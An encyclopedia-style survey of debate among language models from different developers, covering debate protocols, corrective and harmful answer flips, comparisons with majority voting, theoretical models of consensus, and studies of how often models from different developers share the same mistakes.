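# Debate between language models from different developers

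## What a discussion between models is and how it is measured

Debate between language models is a procedure in which two or more large language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers have published experiments on it since 2023, largely to find out whether models can catch each other's mistakes. A debate may use copies of one model (a same-model group) or models from different families (a mixed group). A family is a line of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. Mixed groups are appealing because a model from one family may correctly answer a question that a model from another family gets wrong.

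Models that read each other's answers may drift towards a common answer whether or not it is right. A group can end in agreement because it corrected an error or because it spread one, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the final answers alone. They also need a record of what each model answered before the discussion, and an estimate of how well the same models would have done without it.

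### How the exchange works

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. In a debate, the models communicate only through a controlling program that copies what one model wrote into the prompts of the others. This does not change the models' weights, the numerical parameters set by training, so a model retains nothing from the discussion if a later prompt leaves it out. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 papers that describe 151 debate designs. Models communicated in natural language in 99.3% of the designs, and only 2.0% used the results of debates to update the weights. So a model that "changes its mind" in a debate has, in nearly every case, produced a different answer to a longer prompt.

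Du, Li and colleagues introduced the standard protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They mostly used three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT.

1. Each member answers the question alone.
2. The program pastes the other members' answers, with their reasoning, into each member's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each member writes a new answer, and the program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
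4. The program takes the most frequent final answer as the group's answer.

The fourth step follows the restatement in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). It works only where answers can match exactly, as with a number or a multiple-choice letter. When the task is to write a biography, there are no matching answers to count, so evaluators score each member's text separately.

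Small changes to the second step can affect the outcome. Du and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" and another that presented those opinions as "additional advice". The "advice" wording slowed convergence and gave better final answers. They described their models as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that training on instructions and human feedback was the cause. Some of their debates also ended with every member confidently affirming a wrong answer. Later designs try to make members read each other's answers more critically. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), each member sees its own last answer and shortened versions of the others', and is told to verify those before answering again.

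The discussion also has to fit into the context window, the longest text a model can process at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that seven copies of one Qwen model filled theirs so completely that 93–100% of the final-round answers on three of the tasks were empty. Scoring software counts an empty answer as wrong, so researchers who don't inspect the transcripts can mistake a technical limit for a failure of debate.

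Discussion designs differ in when each participant writes. Of the designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 47.0% have all participants reply at the same time, 42.4% have them reply in turn, and 8.0% alternate between the two. If participants take turns from the start, only the first answer is independent, and it can anchor the rest.

Designs also differ in how they end the discussion. Of the 97 designs with a defined way to settle the result, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% continue until consensus. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, takes consensus to mean that no member disagrees with a proposed solution or, preferably, that every member explicitly agrees. He notes that almost all systems cap the number of rounds because the members may never agree. The answer such a group gives at the end is its consensus answer. Alternatively,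 one member can write a synthesis, a text that records what the members now agree on, what they still dispute and any combined position. A synthesis can record disagreement that a vote or a consensus answer would leave out, but it is much harder to score.

An older line of research uses the word "debate" for a contest before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and Khan and colleagues tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In this research, the experimenters assign each debater a side, and the aim is to help a judge who knows less than the debaters find the truth. Ferreira and colleagues observe that the gains are clearest where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In a debate among peers, nobody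 has to defend an assigned side, every member may revise its answer, and the members themselves need to reach the right one. Eloquent arguments for false answers are a normal part of debate before a judge, but among peers they risk misleading the other members. Results from one procedure are therefore of little use for predicting the other, even though some peer debates also use a judge in a minor role, for instance to break a tied vote.

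### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, answer ten multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The numbers here are invented.

| Questions | Before the exchange | After the exchange | Changes of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | All three right | All three right | None |
| 5–6 | Two right, one wrong | All three right | One wrong to right on each |
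| 7 | Two right, one wrong | All three wrong, same answer | Two right to wrong |
| 8–9 | One right, two wrong with the same answer | All three wrong, same answer | One right to wrong on each |
| 10 | Three different wrong answers | Three different wrong answers | None |

The models agree on four questions before the exchange and on nine after it, but their accuracy falls slightly. A majority vote is right on seven questions before and six after, and the number of correct individual answers drops from 20 to 18 out of 30. Someone who saw only the final answers would see near-perfect agreement, even though three of the nine unanimous answers are wrong.

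A flip is a change of answer between rounds. It is corrective if the answer goes from wrong to right and harmful if it goes from right to wrong. The example has two corrective flips and four harmful ones. The harmful flips on questions 8 and 9 don't change the vote, which was already wrong, but they remove the dissenting answer that would have given a reader reason to doubt the result.

The transcripts that Du and colleagues printed include both kinds of flip. In one problem, a man arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, and the model must work out how many he lost to. One copy of the model answered 25, then changed to the correct answer of 4 after reading the other copy's response. In another problem, a reported concert audience of 48 is overstated by 20%, and the model must find the true figure. The first copy correctly answered 40, and the second answered 38.4. In the next round,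 the first copy wrote that the other solution was incorrect, but then calculated 80% of 48 and changed its answer to 38.4.

Published flip rates should be compared with care because authors divide by different totals. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) defines the harmful rate as the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and the corrective rate as the share of initially wrong answers that become right. In the example, both rates are 20%, since four of 20 right answers became wrong and two of ten wrong answers became right. Accuracy still falls because more answers were right at first. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, c the corrective rate and h the harmful rate, the share of right answers changes by (1 − p)c − ph. When two thirds of the answers are right at first, the corrective rate must be twice the harmful rate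 to keep accuracy unchanged, and the required ratio rises with initial accuracy.

Other papers divide the number of flips by the number of all answers, and their results differ on whether harmful or corrective flips are more common. On MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions, *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 14.85% harmful and 6.11% corrective flips for a standard debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, also found more changes from right to wrong than the reverse. Ferreira and colleagues, across 23 smaller models, found 7.6% corrective and 4.0% harmful flips. The three teams used different models and prompts, so their results can differ without any of them having measured badly, and no single flip rate describes debate in general.

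The invented example makes debate look worse than the nearest real experiment does. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, using three small models in turn. Compared with a vote over the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for the third. In a control, each copy reconsidered its answer equally often without seeing the others' answers. The share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than in this control. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

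Batra and colleagues measure how much independence an exchange removes by converting the correlation between members' correctness, ρ, into a number of effective voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ). Three members count as three voters if their errors are unrelated and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, debating groups were down to 1.02–1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 in the control. The same calculation gives the three models in the table 1.9 effective voters before the exchange and exactly one after it.

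### What to compare a debate with

If three models debate for three rounds and outperform a single answer, the discussion may not have caused the improvement, since the group produced nine answers instead of one. A fairer comparison is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of several independent answers, with no exchange between the models. When all the answers come from one model, this method is called self-consistency. Repeated attempts at a question differ because models choose their words partly at random. Voting often helps because mistakes lead to many different wrong answers, while sound attempts lead to the same answer.

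Du and colleagues included a majority vote in their comparison. On 100 school mathematics problems from a test named GSM8K, debate scored 85.0%, the vote 81.0% and a single answer 77.0%, with margins of error of about four points. But the vote pooled only three answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts on all 1,319 problems of the test. Their debate, which used three first answers and six revisions, scored 83.0%. A vote over three answers scored 82.5%, and a vote over nine scored 88.2%. Debate was therefore slightly more accurate than the small vote, but less accurate than a vote that used as many answers as the debate did. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5 and the scores are out of date, but the flaw in the original comparison, that the vote had fewer answers than the debate,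 does not depend on the model.

An equal-resource comparison fixes this by giving debate and its rival similar amounts of a stated resource. The resource must be stated because methods that use similar amounts of one resource can use very different amounts of another. Ferreira and colleagues compared three models debating for three rounds with nine independent answers. The two methods generated the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to within 6%. But debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because every model has to process the others' answers again in each round. A test that matches the number of answers therefore still favors debate. The gap is far wider when debate is compared with a single answer. For one Qwen model on a set of hard exam questions, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) lists 253 tokens for one answer and 17,401 for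 a three-round debate.

When a debate mixes different models, the baseline it is compared with must also contain the same models in the same proportions. Otherwise a stronger model could raise the debate's score, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the gain to the discussion.

Batra and colleagues used a control in which models reconsider alone, which tests whether reading the others' text adds anything to a second look. Debate had no conclusive accuracy advantage over this control for two of the three models. It did better for the third, mainly because reconsidering alone had made that model worse. They also compare debate with a vote over first answers, which they call compute-matched. By their own definition, though, the vote pools three answers, while the debating copies went on to write nine more. Debate's gain of about one point over the vote therefore probably overstates what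 it offers for the compute it uses.

### How much of the research uses mixed groups

Most of what researchers know about debate concerns models talking to copies of themselves. In their survey, Motger and colleagues found same-model groups in 81.5% of the 151 designs (about 123) and mixed groups in 27.8% (about 42), with some designs appearing in both forms. The mixed-group figure overstates the direct evidence on models from different developers, because they count a group as mixed whenever its members run on different models, even if the same developer made them. GPT models appear in 78.1% of the designs.

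The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so its counts omit later experiments. In the period it covers, researchers often tested mixed groups only as a side experiment. Du and colleagues, for example, tried one pairing across developers, ChatGPT with Google's Bard, on 20 problems. Motger and colleagues caution that when a mixed group scores well, the gain may come from one member's ability rather than from the debate.

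## What theory predicts about talk and accuracy

A vote among models can outperform a single model without any discussion, so anyone arguing for debate has to explain why discussion should improve on a vote over the same models' first answers. Most proofs on this question assume identical models, so how they apply to mixed groups depends on which assumptions a mixed group breaks.

### Voting and shared errors

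Suppose three models each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such models, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. When the models are more often wrong than right, the majority is less accurate than each model alone. If three models are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

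When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough group of identical, independent voters will almost certainly pick the right answer if each voter is more likely to give it than any other single answer. If each of N voters is right with probability p, where p is above one half, the paper shows that the chance of a right majority is at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). This bound is weak for small groups. For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, it is only 21%, while the true chance is 78.4%.

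Independence is the fragile part of the argument, since models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, a study of small models as judges of other models' answers, express the effect of shared errors with the formula

(1/K) e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r]

Here K is the number of members, e is the chance that any one member is wrong, and r is the correlation between two members' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members are always wrong together. Laddha and colleagues call the result the variance of the voted error, though strictly it is the variance of the share of members who are wrong on a question.

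With three members and e = 0.30, the variance of the share in error is 0.07 at r = 0, 0.14 at r = 0.5 and 0.21 at r = 1, the same as for a single model. In all three cases, 30% of the members are wrong on average. When the variance is small, the share in error stays near 30% and seldom passes one half, so the vote is usually right. At r = 1 the members always fail together, so the share is either zero or 100% and the vote is wrong as often as a single model.

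If the three models give the same answer on a fraction r of the questions and err independently on the rest, the vote is right 78.4% of the time at r = 0, 74.2% at r = 0.5 and 70% at r = 1. Adding members does little to fix this, because the variance approaches re(1 − e) as K grows. At r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of members gives the same variance as two independent ones. Batra and colleagues used the same relation to calculate their effective number of voters.

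The correlation describes only pairs of members, so it doesn't determine the vote's accuracy by itself. With e = 0.30 and r = 0.5, the majority of three members can be right anywhere from 59.5% to 80.5% of the time. Accuracy is lowest when mistakes tend to come in twos, since two wrong members outvote the third, and highest when either one member or all three make a mistake, but never exactly two.

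Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from their five best judges. The best jury, which combined two Phi models with a Qwen model, beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. They attribute the small size of the gain to mistakes that the top judges shared.

Debate lowers e in the formula if members correct each other and raises r if they copy each other.

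### A model in which talk changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also modeled the exchange mathematically. Each member has a positive weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The member draws a set of answer probabilities from this distribution, then draws an answer from those probabilities. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for each member that gave that answer, including itself. Its "belief" in the right answer is that answer's share of its total weight.

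Suppose three identical members each have a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that each has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be right, so the expected weight on the right answer after the exchange is 7.8 out of 13, which is again 0.6. In a single debate, the belief rises to 9/13, or 0.69, if all three answers are right and falls to 6/13, or 0.46, if all three are wrong, but the rises and falls cancel across many debates.

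A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The proof requires each member's belief to equal the average belief of the members whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical members who all read one another meet this condition, but members in a line or ring, who read only their neighbors, may not.

The vote's accuracy can change even when the expected belief stays constant. All three members add the same counts to their weights, so their beliefs rise or fall together and their errors become correlated. In the example, the vote is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% after one round. If the starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the members much easier to sway, the vote's accuracy falls to 62.6%. Under these assumptions, debate is slightly worse than voting alone, even though the average member is as accurate as before.

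The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that members count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a sound derivation and a flawed one have equal influence. If members weighed reasons, and right answers came with more convincing ones, beliefs would drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues tested the extreme case with a program that had access to the right answers and stopped any member from abandoning one, and average accuracy rose above that of a vote. They then used the majority answer as a stand-in for the truth and let any member that agreed with it keep its answer. On average, this was more accurate than ordinary debate but not more accurate than the vote.

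Accuracy can also drift downward in real debates. Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy over the rounds as essentially flat, and five copies of a Qwen model did stay at 80% on professional medicine questions. On formal logic, however, the same model's average fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, which is hard to reconcile with a process that has no tendency to rise or fall.

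Mixed groups break the assumption that all members start with the same belief, but this alone makes little difference. Suppose one member has weights of 8 and 2 and two others have 5 and 5. The stronger member's expected belief falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the weaker members' rises from 0.50 to 0.525, so the group's average remains 0.60. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected average stays the same in any group where everyone reads everyone and all members have the same total weight.

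The average does change if some members are harder to sway than others. If the stronger member has weights of 32 and 8, it is as accurate as before but harder to sway, and the exchange raises the group's average from 0.600 to 0.611. If the two weaker members have weights of 20 and 20 each and the stronger member has 8 and 2, the weaker members are harder to sway and the average falls to 0.589. So in this model, a mixed group gains from talk when its stronger members are also harder to sway.

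Choi and colleagues list debate among dissimilar models as a subject for future work. In their experiment with varied debaters, they gave copies of one Qwen model different personas, such as a lawyer and a mathematician, so the results are weak evidence about models from different families.

### When repetition counts as evidence

A less neutral prediction comes from Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, who describe how other members' replies change what a model infers. Their basic notion is the latent concept, the idea behind a text as distinct from its wording. A model infers from its prompt which concepts are likely, then writes an answer that fits them. In a debate the prompt includes the other members' replies, so the probability of a particular new answer is proportional to

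Σ P(answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(reply 1 | θ) × … × P(reply n | θ)

where the sum runs over all concepts θ and every probability is the one that the answering model assigns. The first three factors describe what the model would write alone. The remaining factors are the skew that the replies introduce. Estornell and Liu assume that, once a model has settled on a concept, neither the question nor the replies have any further influence on what it writes. The formula also multiplies the replies together, which treats each as separate evidence.

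For example, suppose a model working alone favors the right concept by 3 to 1, and each wrong reply it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. One such reply reduces the odds to 3 to 2, two reduce them to 3 to 4, and three reduce them to 3 to 8. The odds fall by the same amount if all three replies come from copies of one model making the same mistake, even though the second and third replies then add almost no evidence.

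Estornell and Liu derive an echo-chamber effect from this framework. As a group of identical models grows, the chance that another round will change the concept they find most likely approaches zero. A related effect occurs when enough replies are similar, whoever wrote them. The concept they share then determines the next answer, and the dissenting replies and even the question lose their influence. Both results are limits for very large groups, and a debate among three or five models may be far from those limits. An echo chamber also does no harm if its members were right at the start.

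One theoretical result is that a group's expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more of its members share the same misconception. Under the definition used for this result, a model has a misconception if it rates a wrong concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true concept generates.

Estornell and Liu tested how majority answers influence GPT-3.5, two Llama models and a Mistral model. They picked an answer at random and showed each model eleven replies, varying how many gave that answer. The more replies gave it, the more likely the models were to repeat it, whether or not it was right. The effect weakened when the researchers showed the models only the five replies that differed most from one another.

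In this account, repetition is harmful because the replies are alike, and varied replies can help. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that debate can strengthen a correct hypothesis when the replies are diverse and entrench a shared error when they are correlated. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reaches a similar view using statistical physics, treating each member like a magnetic spin that points one of two ways and tends to line up with the others. When the members' answers have little randomness, individual bias and a tendency to conform can together lock the group into the biased answer. Groups of dissimilar members were less prone to this, both in the mathematics and in experiments. But the spin model reduces every answer to one of two states, so it cannot represent one member persuading another with a good argument.

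Estornell and Liu doubt that mixed groups debate better, although that would seem to follow. Models learn from such similar data, they argue, that a new member will probably have the same misconception. In their experiments, which ran three mixed pairings on four tests, standard debate in the mixed group was less accurate in all twelve cases than debate among copies of the better model, sometimes by only a point or two. A model from another family may make different mistakes, but it may also make more of them, and an average over the members includes both effects.

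### What members can learn from one another

Members that all saw the same question may have no new information to exchange. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing debate with other uses of the same computing resources, states this as a proposition about mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the members' private evidence adds no information about the right answer beyond what everyone saw, then neither does any transcript of their discussion. This is because members produce their messages from their evidence and from chance, and processing evidence cannot create information that the evidence lacks. A perfect reasoner who had seen the shared evidence would therefore do equally well with or without the transcript.

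Private evidence sometimes helps only when it is all combined. For example, three members might each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the tosses gives no clue, but knowing all three settles the question. The members can therefore work out the answer only if they talk and every member reports its toss.

The proposition does not rule out gains from debate among real models, because they are not perfect reasoners. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, yet a model may still miss the solution. If another member writes out a proof, the proof contains no new information in the technical sense, but the reader no longer has to search for one, and checking a proof is often easier than finding it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same qualification. A limited model can improve by doing more computation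 on the same question, whether through communication, longer reasoning or a larger vote. The proposition does not settle which of these works best with the same amount of computation.

Knowledge from training is a further exception. The proposition covers evidence that the members receive with the question, but models also have knowledge stored in their weights. One model may have learned a treaty date that was missing from another's training data. If such knowledge counts as private evidence, the proposition's premise fails, and a message from the first model can inform even a perfect reasoner who knows only what the second model knows. Copies of one model have the same weights, so this reason to expect gains applies only to mixed groups.

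Different evidence helps only if members mention it and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small Llama model a choice among four candidates. The criteria that all five saw favored a wrong candidate. Six more criteria favored the right one, but each copy saw only two of them. A single copy that saw everything chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The debating copies chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and every copy mentioned both of its extra criteria in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might do better, but the test was designed so that sharing evidence would help.

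### The accuracy above which a round does harm

*PACE* turns the balance between corrective and harmful flips into a threshold. Let a be the corrective rate, the chance that a wrong member becomes right in a round, and b the harmful rate, the chance that a right member becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi assumes that both stay constant from round to round and do not depend on how many other members are right. The members' average accuracy then falls in any round that starts above

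p* = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at 60% gains 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 points. A group that starts at 85% changes by 0.15 × 0.30 − 0.85 × 0.10 = −0.04, a loss of 4 points, even though its wrong members are three times as likely to be corrected as its right members are to be misled. Further rounds would bring both groups closer to 75%, with the first at 69.6% and the second at 78.6% after two rounds.

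The same arithmetic applies to a group's majority answer. In counts from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, the initial majority was right on 152 of 200 questions. Debate corrected five of the 48 wrong majorities and overturned six of the 152 right ones. At those rates, 10.4% and 3.9%, the threshold is 72.5%. The group started just above it, at 76%, and finished with one fewer right answer.

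For a round that has already happened, this only restates the result. It can forecast accuracy if the rates carry over to other questions and later rounds, but Estornell and Liu's majority effect is a reason to doubt that they do. A wrong member should be more likely to switch to the right answer when most of the others already give it. If three members are each right 85% of the time, independently, and always adopt the majority's answer, their average accuracy rises to 93.9% after one round, whereas constant rates of 0.30 and 0.10 predict a fall to 81%. A majority vote on their first answers would also have been right 93.9% of the time, so the round improves the members' individual accuracy but not the group's. Estimates of a and b also include changes that the models would have made if they had reconsidered alone.

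Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: useful private evidence, an outside check on proposed changes, and errors that differ between models. Even a fairly poor check can be enough. For the group at 85%, a checker that accepted every change from wrong to right would turn the loss into a gain as long as it accepted fewer than 53% of the changes from right to wrong.

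A mixed group can most easily help by including models that make different errors, but this also improves a simple vote on their first answers. Debate improves on that vote only if it turns wrong majorities into right ones more often than the reverse. This usually requires a minority with the right answer to persuade the majority.

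## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Researchers have tested whether differently trained models make different errors by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Models from different developers share many more mistakes than random guessing would produce, but some of the overlap comes from the questions rather than the models.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

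Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the other questions keeps two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

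Helm's questions have three wrong options, so when two models are both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose among the wrong ones at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. If one member of a group of three is right and the other two are wrong, the wrong two would outvote the right one 60% of the time at Helm's average rate.

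Kim and colleagues also estimated how the rate varies with the models' characteristics. With the other measured characteristics held equal, two models from the same developer matched 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched an estimated 5.0 points more often than two average models on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. So a group of strong models from different developers may share more mistakes than a group of mediocre models from one developer.

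Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80% of the wrong answers to a question fall on one option and 10% on each of the other two, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 66% of the time when both are wrong. This still makes a vote less accurate, since wrong votes concentrate on the tempting option, but replacing one member with a model from another developer may not help.

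Some shared "mistakes" are correct answers marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option, and in six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, but they could account for part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If 2% of a test's answers are mislabeled, they can make up at most 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 20% of the errors of one that scores 90%.

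### Measures that correct for chance

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity with CAPA, which also includes questions that the models answer correctly. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so CAPA adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas some older measures record only that both models were wrong.

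CAPA also uses the probability each model gives every option. Suppose one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. Their top answers differ, but their probabilities are nearly identical. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, they would match half the time. If the first gave A 99% and the second gave B 99%, they would match only 2% of the time. Goel and colleagues also found with this measure that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

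For newer models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, there are measurements by Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected five answers per question from each of 38 models on ten sets of tests, ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then compared this share with the one expected if the two models erred independently, using the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. The result, κ, is

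κ = (observed share − expected share)/(1 − expected share)

For example, suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time, and two wrong answers to the same question match half the time. If the models err independently, both are wrong in a quarter of the cases in which at least one is, so they should give the same wrong answer in 12.5% of those cases. An observed share of 25% would give a κ of 0.14. Tieman and Markou report averages from 0.08 to 0.17 for groups of model pairs, so these models share wrong answers more often than independent ones would, even after the correction for tempting options. But the correction does not remove the effect of difficulty. If most models get hard questions wrong, κ will be positive even for pairs that have nothing else in common.

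### Similar replies to open-ended prompts

Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models also give similar replies to open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer. Tieman and Markou took 100 prompts from the same collection and sampled 50 replies per prompt from each model. They used a small language model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was between 0.61 and 0.84 for each of the 703 pairs of models. Some similarity is unavoidable because replies to the same prompt share a subject, but the replies sometimes shared more than that. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and IBM's Granite 4.1 built their replies to one prompt around the same pun about peanuts.

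Tieman and Markou found almost no relation between how similar two models' replies are in meaning and how often the models make the same mistakes. The average κ was 0.141 for the pairs whose replies were most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the least similar pairs.

Tieman and Markou had more success with a comparison of wording patterns. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its regularities, so two replies that share regularities take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou measured this saving and subtracted the part they could predict from the same replies with their characters shuffled. The average κ fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for those with the least similar. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held equal, the rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared failure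 was weak, at −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), but it was negative on all ten sets of tests. They leave open whether a group chosen this way would be more accurate.

### Panels of judges

Votes among models that judge other models' work indicate more directly what mixing developers achieves. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, the members of the best three-judge jury were right on 89.55%, 89.51% and 88.75% of 64,824 judgments. The jury was right on 89.61%, but would have been right on 96.8% if its members' errors had been unrelated. Its gain of 0.06 points over its best member is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points that Laddha and colleagues give for a single judge's accuracy. The judges could only mark a solution correct or incorrect, so two judges that were wrong about the same solution always agreed with each other.

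All ten juries were drawn from Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A jury of three Phi models scored 88.87%. Replacing one of them with a Qwen model of almost the same accuracy raised the score to 88.91%.

As with the leaderboards, faulty labels may account for some of the overlap. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, six Phi and Qwen judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they were allowed to reason. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the test requires. But the judges could see the reference answer, and if the program that labeled the solutions got a fifth of them wrong, every good judge would also score about 80%. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their program may misclassify some solutions, but expect this to be rare.

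They also ran seven three-judge debates with the full token allowance, and all seven were less accurate than their strongest member alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points. They attribute this to bare verdicts giving the members little to discuss, so that a confident wrong verdict can persuade a member that was right. These debates are poor evidence about mixing developers, because five used copies of one model and the group with the largest loss had three different Qwen models. Only one group had members from two developers, a Llama model from Meta and two Qwen models. It scored 83.89%, 2.07 points below its best member. A vote among such unequal members might also have scored below the best one, and none of the juries had the same members as a debate.

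The result most favorable to mixed panels comes from *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents notice risks and act safely. The researchers needed a panel of models to label the agents' reasoning and actions, and had people label 243 samples for comparison. They tested all ten possible three-judge panels from two OpenAI models, two Anthropic models and one Google model. The table lists the best single judge and the four most accurate panels. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages and counts a sample without a majority as a failure.

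| Judges | Developers | Samples with a majority | Accuracy on those samples | Right out of 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 231 | 78.4% | 181 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 233 | 74.7% | 174 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 223 | 74.4% | 166 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 237 | 73.8% | 175 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 1 | 243 | 74.1% | 180 |

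Shang and colleagues conclude that drawing judges from different developers improves a panel. The best panel also included GPT-4o, the least accurate of the five judges, and did better than the same panel with GPT-5.4 in its place, which suggests that its members complemented each other. But the samples are too few to support much. The best panel leads the best two-developer panel by 4.0 points, while the standard error of its own accuracy is about 2.7 points. The second-best three-developer panel leads by only 0.3 points, and only when samples without a majority are left out. Over all 243 samples, it was right on one fewer than the panel with two OpenAI models and Gemini, and the best panel was right on only one more than Gemini alone. The other two three-developer panels, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not among the top four.

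Agreement among the judges was still a good sign of accuracy. All five chose the same label on 86 samples, and 97.7% of those labels matched the human reference. On the 140 samples where the most common label was not unanimous, it matched the reference about 64% of the time. The judges had not seen one another's labels, so their agreement is better evidence than it would be after a discussion.

A panel also needs accurate members, even if accurate models share more errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants, with human ratings as the standard. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used recent models from five developers, although the errors of randomly chosen models were less correlated.

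### Why the mistakes overlap

The best-supported explanation for these shared mistakes is that some models have a common origin. On Hugging Face, where developers disclose how they built their models, Kim and colleagues found that pairs with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer 7.6 points more often, separately from the effect of having the same developer. On Helm, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. But common origin cannot explain most of the overlap between developers, because models with different architectures and developers also shared many errors.

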